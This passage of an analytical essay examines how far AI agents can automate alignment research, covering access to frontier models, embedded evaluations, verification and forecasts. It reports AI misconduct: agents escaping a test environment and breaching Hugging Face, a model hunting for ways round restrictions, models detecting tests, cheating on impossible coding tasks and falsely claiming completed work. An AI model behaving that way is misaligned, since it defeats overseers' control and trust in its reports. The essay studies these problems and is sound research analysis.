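As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast whether a method will work before anyone tries it. Agents would then run long experiments only on the most promising ideas. The forecasts could also help them decide when to stop an experiment early and identify which short, low-compute measurements reliably predict the outcome of long, compute-heavy ones.

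Even mediocre forecasts of which ideas will work could greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose that 5 of 100 ideas would work. Testing them in random order would take about 20 experiments per success. Now suppose a forecaster approves 80% of the ideas that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. It approves 23 ideas, of which 4 work, so each success takes fewer than 6 experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, good forecasts replace computing power with labour. They would also shorten the calendar time when experiments must run one after another.

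The forecaster is hard to train because it has to learn from past experiments, and few of those were long experiments on frontier models. A laboratory could train it on thousands of half-hour trials instead, but a method's success in those may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves on the third day of a project. Stopping experiments early has a similar weakness, because it misses failures that would appear later.

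When a forecaster rejects a good idea, the mistake also goes unnoticed, because nobody runs the experiment. A laboratory would have to keep testing a random sample of the rejected ideas to find out how often this happens. In the example above, only one of the 77 rejected ideas would have worked, so this check would take a fair number of long experiments.

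## Getting data and models, and getting results adopted

Predicting which experiment will work is little use to researchers who don't have access to the model they need to run it on. In biology, progress on predicting protein structures was limited by a lack of data. In 2020, after biologists had worked on the problem for about fifty years, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurement. It was trained on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. Measuring a single structure could take months or years. In 1990 the archive held only about 500, and a better program could not have made up for the missing structures.

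In the interviews with AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a limit more often than data, in 11 interviews compared with 5. But alignment researchers need some data that most AI research can do without, such as records of models misbehaving, and there is no public archive of those records.

### What alignment research needs and who holds it

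| What researchers need | What they use it for | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of frontier models (the numbers that training sets) | Retraining a model or examining its internals | The developer, unless it publishes them |
| Training records and partly trained versions | Finding when a fault arose and what caused it | The developer |
| Logs of real use | Seeing how models behave outside tests | The developer and its business customers |
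| Incident reports | Learning which failures actually happen | The developer, those affected and sometimes a regulator |
| Genuine examples of the most feared failures | Testing whether a remedy or detector works | Possibly nobody yet |

Developers publish little about their data and models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The criteria and the list of companies had changed, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. IBM scored 95, which suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice, although IBM doesn't make the most capable models.

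Researchers who study how people and AI work together have particular trouble getting logs of real use. Participants in the workshop behind *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) complained that the best examples are held by private companies. They cited a lack of theory even more often, which more data would not directly fix.

Incident reports are also patchy. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the breach did not trigger California's reporting law, which covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the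 main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

Real examples of new failures tend to appear first inside AI companies. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. According to IT Brief, earlier models had tended to stop when they hit a restriction, but this one kept looking for ways around it. Outside researchers could not have studied that behaviour at the time, because only OpenAI's staff had access to the model.

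### Researchers inside and outside the laboratories

The experiments by Chen and colleagues on ten alignment failures allow a rough comparison of what the two groups can do. University researchers could repeat most of that work, because it used small open models and the code and benchmarks are published. They couldn't repeat the trial on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic has that checkpoint.

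Outsiders who want to study frontier models usually get much less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading the replies, from white-box access, which includes inspecting a model's internal activity and retraining it. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

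These arrangements exist for safety testing, and research needs more access than they provide. Trying an idea for reducing sycophancy, for example, requires retraining the model, which black-box access doesn't allow. Even for testing, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining the finished model is too late. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo says the Hugging Face breach also arose at a much earlier stage of development than outsiders normally see. Apollo sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

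One answer is to let outsiders work inside the company. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had opened its internal systems to METR's researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

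The pilots seem to offer less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the terms much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing the company's own alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader plan, in which six staff would spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, during training, evaluation and internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI says it gives Apollo models, training records, monitoring information, staff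 support and computing power.

Even the narrower version gives Apollo more access than outsiders normally have, and Apollo may publish the limits it worked under. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilots for similar reasons but insisted that they did not fulfil the promise. Access can also shrink. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would give the AI Security Institute its new models to test.

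### What can replace access

If agents make research labour cheap, outsiders might make up for poor access to a model with more queries and more analysis. Goyal and colleagues tested how far this works in simulated audits. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and few queries, then access and queries can substitute for each other on that task.

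How much access, queries and larger probes helped depended on what the auditor was looking for. Queries and probe size mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access was decisive for detecting a developer who reports the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked, and access to the network's early layers helped most. The probes also needed access to the model's internals to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, though extra queries and larger probes helped modestly. For kinds of lies the probes had not been trained on, larger probes still helped, but more access did not always help.

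Most of the audited models were tiny classifiers, and Goyal and colleagues note that better methods might get more out of the same resources. Still, access was harder to replace in the cases involving lying and manipulated evidence, which are much closer to what alignment researchers worry about than group averages are. Black-box tests may also be getting weaker. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that models increasingly detect tests and adapt their behaviour, so adding more prompts may only produce more well-behaved answers.

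### Whether agents can make what is missing

Agents could also build the missing data themselves, and they already do so for known failures. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 74% of the agents' methods drew on the target model's own outputs for training data. The best solution for the Opus 4.8 checkpoint took its roughly 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, while Tülu 3, an openly documented training pipeline, used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Tülu 3 had many more aims than correcting ten faults, so the comparison favours the agents. But larger training sets didn't raise the agents' scores, so a shortage of training examples doesn't seem to be holding back this kind of work.

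Researchers can also build flawed models on purpose. Goyal and colleagues cite an "auditing game" in which teams investigated a model that had a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not. Agents could produce hundreds of such models, each with a different flaw, and outsiders could do the same with open models. Researchers could practice on them, although it is hard to know whether an artificial failure resembles a real one.

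New failures are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues write that without a benchmark, agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". They propose a tool that generates a realistic evaluation from a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure. If it worked, researchers might need only a handful of real cases instead of thousands, but at present those cases would usually have to come from the developer.

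DeepMind had AlphaFold predict about 350,000 further structures and then trained it on the confident predictions. This worked because AlphaFold had already learned from measured structures, and biologists could compare its predictions with new measurements. Alignment researchers are in a similar position when they study sycophancy, but they may have no measured cases to start from when they study an AI that sabotages its successor.

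### Whether developers use what researchers find

A remedy makes AI safer only if a developer uses it. Fort and colleagues found that ideas can keep coming while growth weakens, and alignment research could likewise keep producing findings while safety improves more slowly. There is little evidence either way, because nobody seems to have taken a sample of published alignment findings and counted how many a developer adopted, or how long it took. Outsiders would struggle to do this, since companies disclose so little about how they train their models.

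A few techniques can be traced from publication to use. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere published a method for training AI from human preferences in 2017. OpenAI made language models trained this way its default four and a half years later, in January 2022. Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, in December 2022 and released Claude, which used it, the following March. Meta used direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train on preferences, in Llama 3 less than a year after a Stanford paper described it in May 2023.

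The range is wide, and all three examples are successes, so they can't show how often good findings go unused. The three methods also made models more pleasant to use or cheaper to train, which gave companies a commercial reason to adopt them. Companies might take much longer to adopt a remedy that makes a model slightly safer but slightly less useful.

Developers also have good reasons to be slow to adopt new methods. A method that works on small models may do little in a production training system, as Wen and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4. A remedy for one fault can also worsen another. Chen and colleagues mention consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer however a user frames the question but can entrench bad tendencies the model already has. In the Opus 4.8 trial, they therefore had the agent work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that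 made one of them significantly worse.

Agents could speed up part of this because they read the literature and try what they find, which people often don't have time to do. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review from a sycophancy run, the best score fell from 29% to 21%, though they ran each condition only once. The agents' methods for jailbreaks and sycophancy built directly on papers from 2023 and 2024.

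The decision to change a product takes longer. Suppose people need three months to find a remedy and the developer needs another three to test and approve it. If agents find the remedy in three days, the total falls from six months to just over three, so the remedy arrives less than twice as fast. The delay has less effect on the number of remedies, because a developer can put twenty into the next training run and test them together. It slows progress most when researchers must see how one released model behaves before designing a remedy for the next.

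Companies can act fast on their own failures. After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, improved the model's training and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring limited use. The people who found the fault worked for the company that had to fix it. Findings from outside must go through more steps before a company adopts them, and I know of no comparable record of a company acting on one.

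### Whether institutions are the main limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, uses obstacles like these to make a general argument against what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research. The claim is that alignment research is slow because the AI doing it isn't capable enough yet. On this view, more capable models are more dangerous but also better at alignment research, so safety work speeds up along with the risk. Some forecasters have inferred that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

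The paper argues that the big claim identifies the wrong bottleneck. It says useful progress depends on institutional capacity, which has to be built, and that structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does. If so, a more capable model would not bring a matching increase in alignment progress, and safety work could fall behind the risk just when forecasters expect it to catch up.

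This looks too strong as a claim about all alignment research. Capability has clearly been a limit, as the rising success rates of OpenAI's agents during 2026 suggest. Sufficiently capable AI could also relieve the shortage of researchers that Wen and colleagues describe and the shortage of precise questions that Africa describes, though Africa doubts that AI will relieve the second shortage soon.

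The paper is more convincing about work that needs someone's permission. Altman promised employee-level access on 12 September, and OpenAI announced its agreements 65 days later. Smarter agents would not have made the negotiations much shorter. If Apollo's four-month pilot began when the agreements were announced, it will end in mid-March, six months after the promise. This one pilot, which Apollo already considers too narrow, would then have taken up all of a six-month critical period, or half of a twelve-month one.

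But a laboratory's own researchers don't have to negotiate for access to model weights, and they have produced most of the automated alignment research so far. Institutions can also agree on access terms, secure facilities and rules for adopting remedies before the agents are ready. The barriers reflect willingness as well as capacity, since Anthropic gave METR wider access than OpenAI has given Apollo. So the argument counts most against forecasts that assume independent researchers will check the work as fast as agents produce it, and much less against forecasts of what a developer could do alone.

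## Checking results

Even researchers with full access to a model have to check whether a finding about it is correct. Checking takes much more effort in some fields than in others. A computer can now check a long mathematical proof within a day, while drug companies need years of patient trials to learn whether a drug works. Some alignment research is nearly as easy to check as a proof, and some may be harder to check than a drug.

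### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language dating from 2013 that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean saves mathematicians from repeatedly checking their work by hand.

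Alpöge released no paper for people to read. As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, a referee would need almost 14 years to read that much. Volunteers confirmed the proof in one day, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the four things they established:

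- Lean's main library, Mathlib, states the hypothesis correctly. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
- The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

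*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, run at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein used Claude to run the check, but the result didn't depend on Claude's opinion of the proof, because Lean's checkers accepted or rejected each step.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not itself fully prove any of them.

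AI can easily produce more mathematics than people can check, unless the proofs come with code that a computer can check. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours. According to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with such code. Somebody has to read the other 400 or so. We can infer little from the three withdrawals about how many of those are wrong, since nobody could have read them all in a day.

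Computers did almost all the checking for the Riemann hypothesis, but people had to decide whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians intended. That was easy because the hypothesis is short and experts had already agreed on how to write it. Alignment researchers rarely have a short, agreed statement like this. Carlsmith lists some attempts to write one, including work to formalise what an agent is and what it means to defend a model against backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour).

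Suppose an agent proved that a certain training method never produces a deceptive model. The proof checker Lean could confirm the proof, but people would still have to judge whether its definition of "deceptive" covered everything they were worried about, and whether a real model met the theorem's assumptions. Even so, checking the result would be much easier, since a page of definitions takes far less work to review than a thousand pages of argument.

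### Why new drugs became so expensive to find

Drug discovery shows that research productivity can fall even when generating candidates gets cheap, if checking them stays expensive. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had fallen about 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

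Bloom and colleagues found a smaller, fivefold fall, partly because they started in 1970 and adjusted spending for wages rather than prices. The trend has also improved since 2010, though Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* calls the improvement modest and notes that many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases.

The fall is surprising because the tools for finding drugs improved so much. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800 times over the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Screening a collection of compounds had also become ten times cheaper. Yet drugs became more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s, and failures account for most of the cost of a successful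 drug. If companies had mainly been short of candidates, the better tools should have made research far more productive.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the laboratory tests companies use to choose drugs for trials have, on average, become worse at predicting what will work in patients. Good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure, for example, identified drugs that worked well in people. Those drugs are now cheap generics, so companies have little reason to look for more. Research has moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory models are poor.

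Earlier researchers could also test many ideas directly on patients, sometimes in ways that would horrify people today. These experiments were often badly designed by modern standards, but they measured something very close to what doctors wanted to know.

This claim is more specific than the usual one, that the easy discoveries are gone. Scannell and Bosley point out that the usual claim can be circular, because people infer that the remaining discoveries are hard from the fact that research has slowed. However, they offer their own account as a hypothesis. Their model shows that worse tests could explain the decline, but nobody has measured how well the industry's tests predicted results over those 60 years.

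### Better tests or more candidates

Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 50 would work. Its laboratory test passes 80% of the drugs that would work (the test's sensitivity) and rejects 95% of those that wouldn't (its specificity). The test passes 40 good drugs and about 48 bad ones. If the company screens 10,000 similar candidates, it gets 400 good drugs and 475 bad ones, so over half of those it sends to trials will still fail. If it instead improves the test's specificity to 99%, the original 1,000 candidates yield 40 good drugs and about 10 bad ones, so about four in five will succeed.

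A larger search can also help because a company with more candidates can be more selective. In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate has a test score and a true value in patients, and the company takes forward only the candidates with the highest scores. The correlation between the score and the true value is the test's "predictive validity".

Suppose that one candidate in 100 would succeed, the company picks the best scorer in every 10,000, and the correlation is 0.4. In the model, about 21% of the chosen candidates will succeed. If the company picks the best scorer in every 100,000 instead, the share rises to 28%. If it still picks from every 10,000 but raises the correlation to 0.5, the share rises to 35%.

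Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many candidates. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise. When the correlation is very low, even a vastly larger search hardly helps.

Alignment agents are in a similar position when they search for remedies. A benchmark score corresponds to the laboratory test, and the released model's behaviour corresponds to the result in patients. Chen and colleagues' agents found a remedy that worked well on one prompt-injection benchmark and hardly at all on a related one, which shows how low a benchmark's predictive validity can be. Adding agents to such a search mostly raises benchmark scores. Building a benchmark that predicts real behaviour a little better may contribute more than adding thousands of agents.

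The comparison with drugs is in some ways too optimistic. An agent that revises its remedy after each score can end up exploiting the test's flaws, whereas a molecule does not adapt to the test. Clinical trials would also keep most of the 48 bad drugs in the example off the market, but no one can run an equivalent trial on an AI system that might do serious harm if it fails.

For faults in current models, though, alignment researchers have an advantage over drug companies. A drug company can't give thousands of untested molecules to people to find out how well its laboratory test predicts their effects. Alignment researchers can run a model through thousands of realistic conversations, measure how often it is sycophantic, and compare the result with its benchmark score. If the benchmark's predictive validity is low, they can improve it.

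### Mistakes that reviewers miss

The absence of a safe final trial is central to Bowkis and colleagues' argument. They examine how automated alignment research could fail because honest agents produce work that looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside the possibilities that agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a solution.

Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and most of them are outcome-gradable. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down a rule for doing so. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because training an agent to satisfy human judges will then teach it their mistakes.

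Scientists have often made such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could correct their mistake because they could keep testing the idea, whereas alignment researchers might discover a mistake only when it causes a catastrophe.

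Bowkis and colleagues describe two especially important tasks of this kind: deciding what results on proxies imply about a more powerful system, and combining many results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. They add that work that looks crisp often involves smaller judgements of the same kind. For example, an agent that automatically searches for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees.

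People make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors by AI may be harder to spot:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.
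- Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may hurry, and connections between results become harder to see.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

The first reason has the strongest support because it follows from how developers train models. There is also some evidence that models misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of cases. They acknowledge that people can now catch many such errors fairly easily. The tests also don't compare AI with people, so they can't show that AI research contains more hidden errors than human research.

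The second reason could even count in favour of automation. If people and AI make different mistakes, each can catch some that the other would miss, so a mixed team could be more reliable than either alone. The fifth reason mostly concerns future systems, though there is already a proof, that of the four colour theorem, that nobody has read in full. Mathematicians can rely on it because computers checked it, but an argument about whether a model is scheming couldn't be checked that way.

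### Evidence that shares a flaw

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose a developer gives a model five tests, and each misses a certain fault 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss the fault only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If they all share one flaw, such as assuming that the model can't tell it is being tested, they could all miss it up to 20% of the time.

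The table shows how much this matters for someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had the fault. It assumes that a model without the fault always passes. In the middle row, there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all the tests miss the fault, and otherwise the tests miss it independently of one another.

| How the tests are related | Chance that all five miss the fault | Chance that a model which passes all five has it |
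|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 5% chance of a shared flaw | 5% | 0.6% |
| Always fail together | 20% | 2% |

Even a small chance that the tests share a flaw makes them more than 150 times as likely to all miss the fault as independent tests would be. Adding more tests of the same kind would barely help, because the flaw would affect those too. All of the tests would still miss the fault 5% of the time, even if there were a hundred of them.

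Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, the ten papers may provide little more evidence than one. Results can be related because the same model produced them, the same kind of people reviewed them, or they use the same methods. Some of these connections are easy to spot, but others may appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

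Drug researchers have the same problem when they combine laboratory tests. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a company that uses one test with a 0.9 correlation with the outcome screens 14 candidates for each good drug it finds. If it instead uses three tests, each with a 0.6 correlation with the outcome and with each of the others, it screens 70, and a larger share of the drugs that pass are bad. Adding a second test can make the selection worse if it mostly repeats the first and predicts the outcome poorly. Tests are most useful together when each predicts the outcome but they otherwise have little in common.

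An alignment team could therefore combine tests that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as conversations with the model, measurements of its internal activity and a study of its training records. To measure how often the tests fail together, the team could plant faults in models and count how many escape every test. If 5% of faults escape every test, planting about 60 would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one escape. The estimate would be useful only if the planted faults resembled real ones.

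### Judging the work and judging how it was made

People often accept research without checking it in detail because they trust how it was produced. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and contrasts it with output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself. To judge a string theory textbook, for example, you could try to follow its claims or ask about the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements combine the two. A manager may be able to find a programmer's honest mistakes but not a deliberately hidden bug, so the manager's review is good enough only if there is also reason to think the programmer is honest.

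A researcher usually has good grounds for believing that a colleague is trying to do good work. The grounds for believing this of an AI agent are weaker, because it might instead be trying to please its reviewer or get a high score. People therefore have to check an agent's work more carefully than a colleague's, even if the agent is just as capable.

Researchers can improve both kinds of evaluation. To examine the work itself, they can use scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge things they could not judge alone. One version breaks a question into parts that are easier to check. Carlsmith doubts that this works for every question, since a large team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however well they divided it up. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the parts will be fuzzy too, and that existing methods have no good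 way to combine answers that share uncertainties.

Researchers can examine the process by studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they can't. They might train a model on easy physics problems, test whether it works as honestly and carefully on harder ones, and use the result to predict how it will behave on problems too hard for them to check. They can also look for signs of deception in its internal activity. Both methods become much less reliable if the model is scheming, because it could behave well only on problems that people can check.

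Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental alignment work, which resembles ordinary science and produces predictions that other researchers can test. He is more worried about conceptual work, because human experts already disagree about which of it is good. But automating experimental work could help with conceptual work too, since agents could run huge numbers of experiments on methods of evaluation.

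For example, researchers could take recent results in string theory that an AI has not seen, and test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the right answers. They could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues, who are much more pessimistic, recommend similar experiments. The main weakness of these tests is that they need questions with known answers, so a method that passes them might still fail on questions experts can't settle.

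### Whether checking is easier than doing the work

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If this is true of most alignment research, people could check far more work than they could produce. Suppose a project takes one researcher ten days and another researcher needs one day to check it. If agents do the project almost instantly, the total time falls from 11 days to about one, so the process becomes about 11 times as fast even though checking is now the bottleneck. If checking takes as long as the work itself, the process becomes only about twice as fast.

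The larger gain seems realistic for work with a clear score. Wen and colleagues found their agents' ideas quick to understand, although the team also had to catch some cheating. But people had designed the agents' task, and its outcomes could be graded. A reviewer could see what a method did and how well it scored, without having to decide what the score implied about a much more capable model.

AI can also make checking faster. At about the time of the Riemann proof, a mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. No one could have read the draft that fast. AI reviewers are especially useful when they can point to a specific error, because a person can then confirm it without redoing the whole check.

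An AI reviewer's approval is less reassuring. If the same model wrote the research, the reviewer may share its blind spots, and the approval adds little. A model from another company would be more independent, although developers train on similar data with similar methods. Laboratories could also test this by putting known errors into research papers and counting how many each reviewer finds.

Another reason for hope, according to Carlsmith, is that other industries have the same problem. Companies want AI to design products, plan businesses and find cures for cancer, all of which are hard to evaluate. They will spend heavily on better ways to judge AI's work, and alignment researchers can use what they develop. But companies can often make a mistake and try again, so methods that are good enough for them may not be good enough for deciding whether to release a dangerous system. The methods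 might also come too late if developers automate AI research before other sciences.

### Which alignment research is hard to check

The optimists and pessimists are mostly describing different kinds of work:

| Work | What can test it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem about AI | Lean | Whether the definitions and assumptions fit real systems |
| Reducing a known fault, such as sycophancy | Benchmarks and simulated conversations | Whether the tests predict behaviour in real use |
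| Explaining a behaviour from a model's internals | Interventions on the components involved | Whether the explanation leaves out something important |
| Deciding which future failures to worry about | Argument, and sometimes experiments on weaker models | Nearly everything |
| Assessing whether a powerful model is safe to release | No direct test before release | How relevant each result is, and what flaws the results share |

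Carlsmith's optimism fits work on theorems, known faults and model internals, where further tests will usually reveal errors. For this work, verification is probably not the main constraint. Agents can already run most of the tests themselves, and a good benchmark or enough processors for long experiments are often harder to get.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies best to the final assessment of a powerful model. Checking may well limit that task more than anything else does, and faster agents would not change this. Bowkis and colleagues have not shown that the assessment will go wrong, or how often, but an assessor who gets it wrong may not be able to try again.

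This affects the pace of research less than it may seem to, because a developer needs only one such assessment per new model. A small group of experts could spend months on it while agents continued with other work. Their main difficulty would be how much evidence they had to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then testing whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Experts could review those studies much more carefully than thousands of papers. But an accurate condensation would keep any flaw that all the original papers shared.

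## What the evidence does to the forecasts

People were forecasting automated alignment research well before agents could do much research of any kind. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the plan would probably work, partly because evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it.

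The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company dissolved the team, and Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. We can infer little from this about whether agents can do the research, since the team never had a capable agent to scale up. The 2023 plan was to solve the problem by July 2027 with the help of an automated AI researcher. That deadline will be very hard to meet in any case, because OpenAI now aims to have such a researcher, which could work on alignment as well as capabilities, by March 2028, eight months after the deadline.

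### Forecasts from 2026

Leike moved to Anthropic and grew more optimistic. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". By then, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and running standard experiments mostly by itself. The team had worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but had still made little progress and didn't know why. Leike doubts that this lack of progress has to stop automation, because many areas of alignment research already have a usable score and decisions that need taste take up only a small part of researchers' time.

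But the time spent on those decisions is a poor measure of how much depends on them. Choosing an experiment may take an hour, and a bad choice can waste weeks of processor time. A reader of the essay also objected that engineering is full of small judgements, such as what to plot, and that nobody can double-check them all.

The essay also gives a rough idea of how much AI was helping in late 2025. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 to 90 people with the tools do as much work as 100 without them, the tools made each person about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive.

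Other forecasts concern when the work will happen. Some researchers expect most of it to fall in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes this claim. In The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Ajeya Cotra of METR similarly expects a potentially short window for safety work done with powerful AI.

Africa made separate predictions for different kinds of work, which makes them easier to check:

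| Kind of work | Prediction in March 2026 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified experiment | Nearly all automated within 6 to 12 months | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October |
| Well-scoped mathematics and theory | May lag behind experimental work by 6 to 12 months | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November |
| Turning a vague worry into a precise question | About a twofold improvement, with no step change within 18 months | An agent built harder benchmarks when a person wrote the specification |
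| Deciding which directions matter | Probably the last to be automated | People still set OpenAI's research priorities |

The prediction about experiments has until March 2027 to come true, but at OpenAI it looks too fast. In the six months to July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully there needed at least one human intervention. However, researchers give agents tasks that are less well specified than the ones Africa had in mind. The prediction about mathematics was too slow. The predictions about judgement have held up so far, though the quantitative evidence on turning worries into precise questions is still "thin", as Africa described it.

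### How earlier AI forecasts have fared

The recent record of AI forecasting is evidence against dismissing these forecasts as hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

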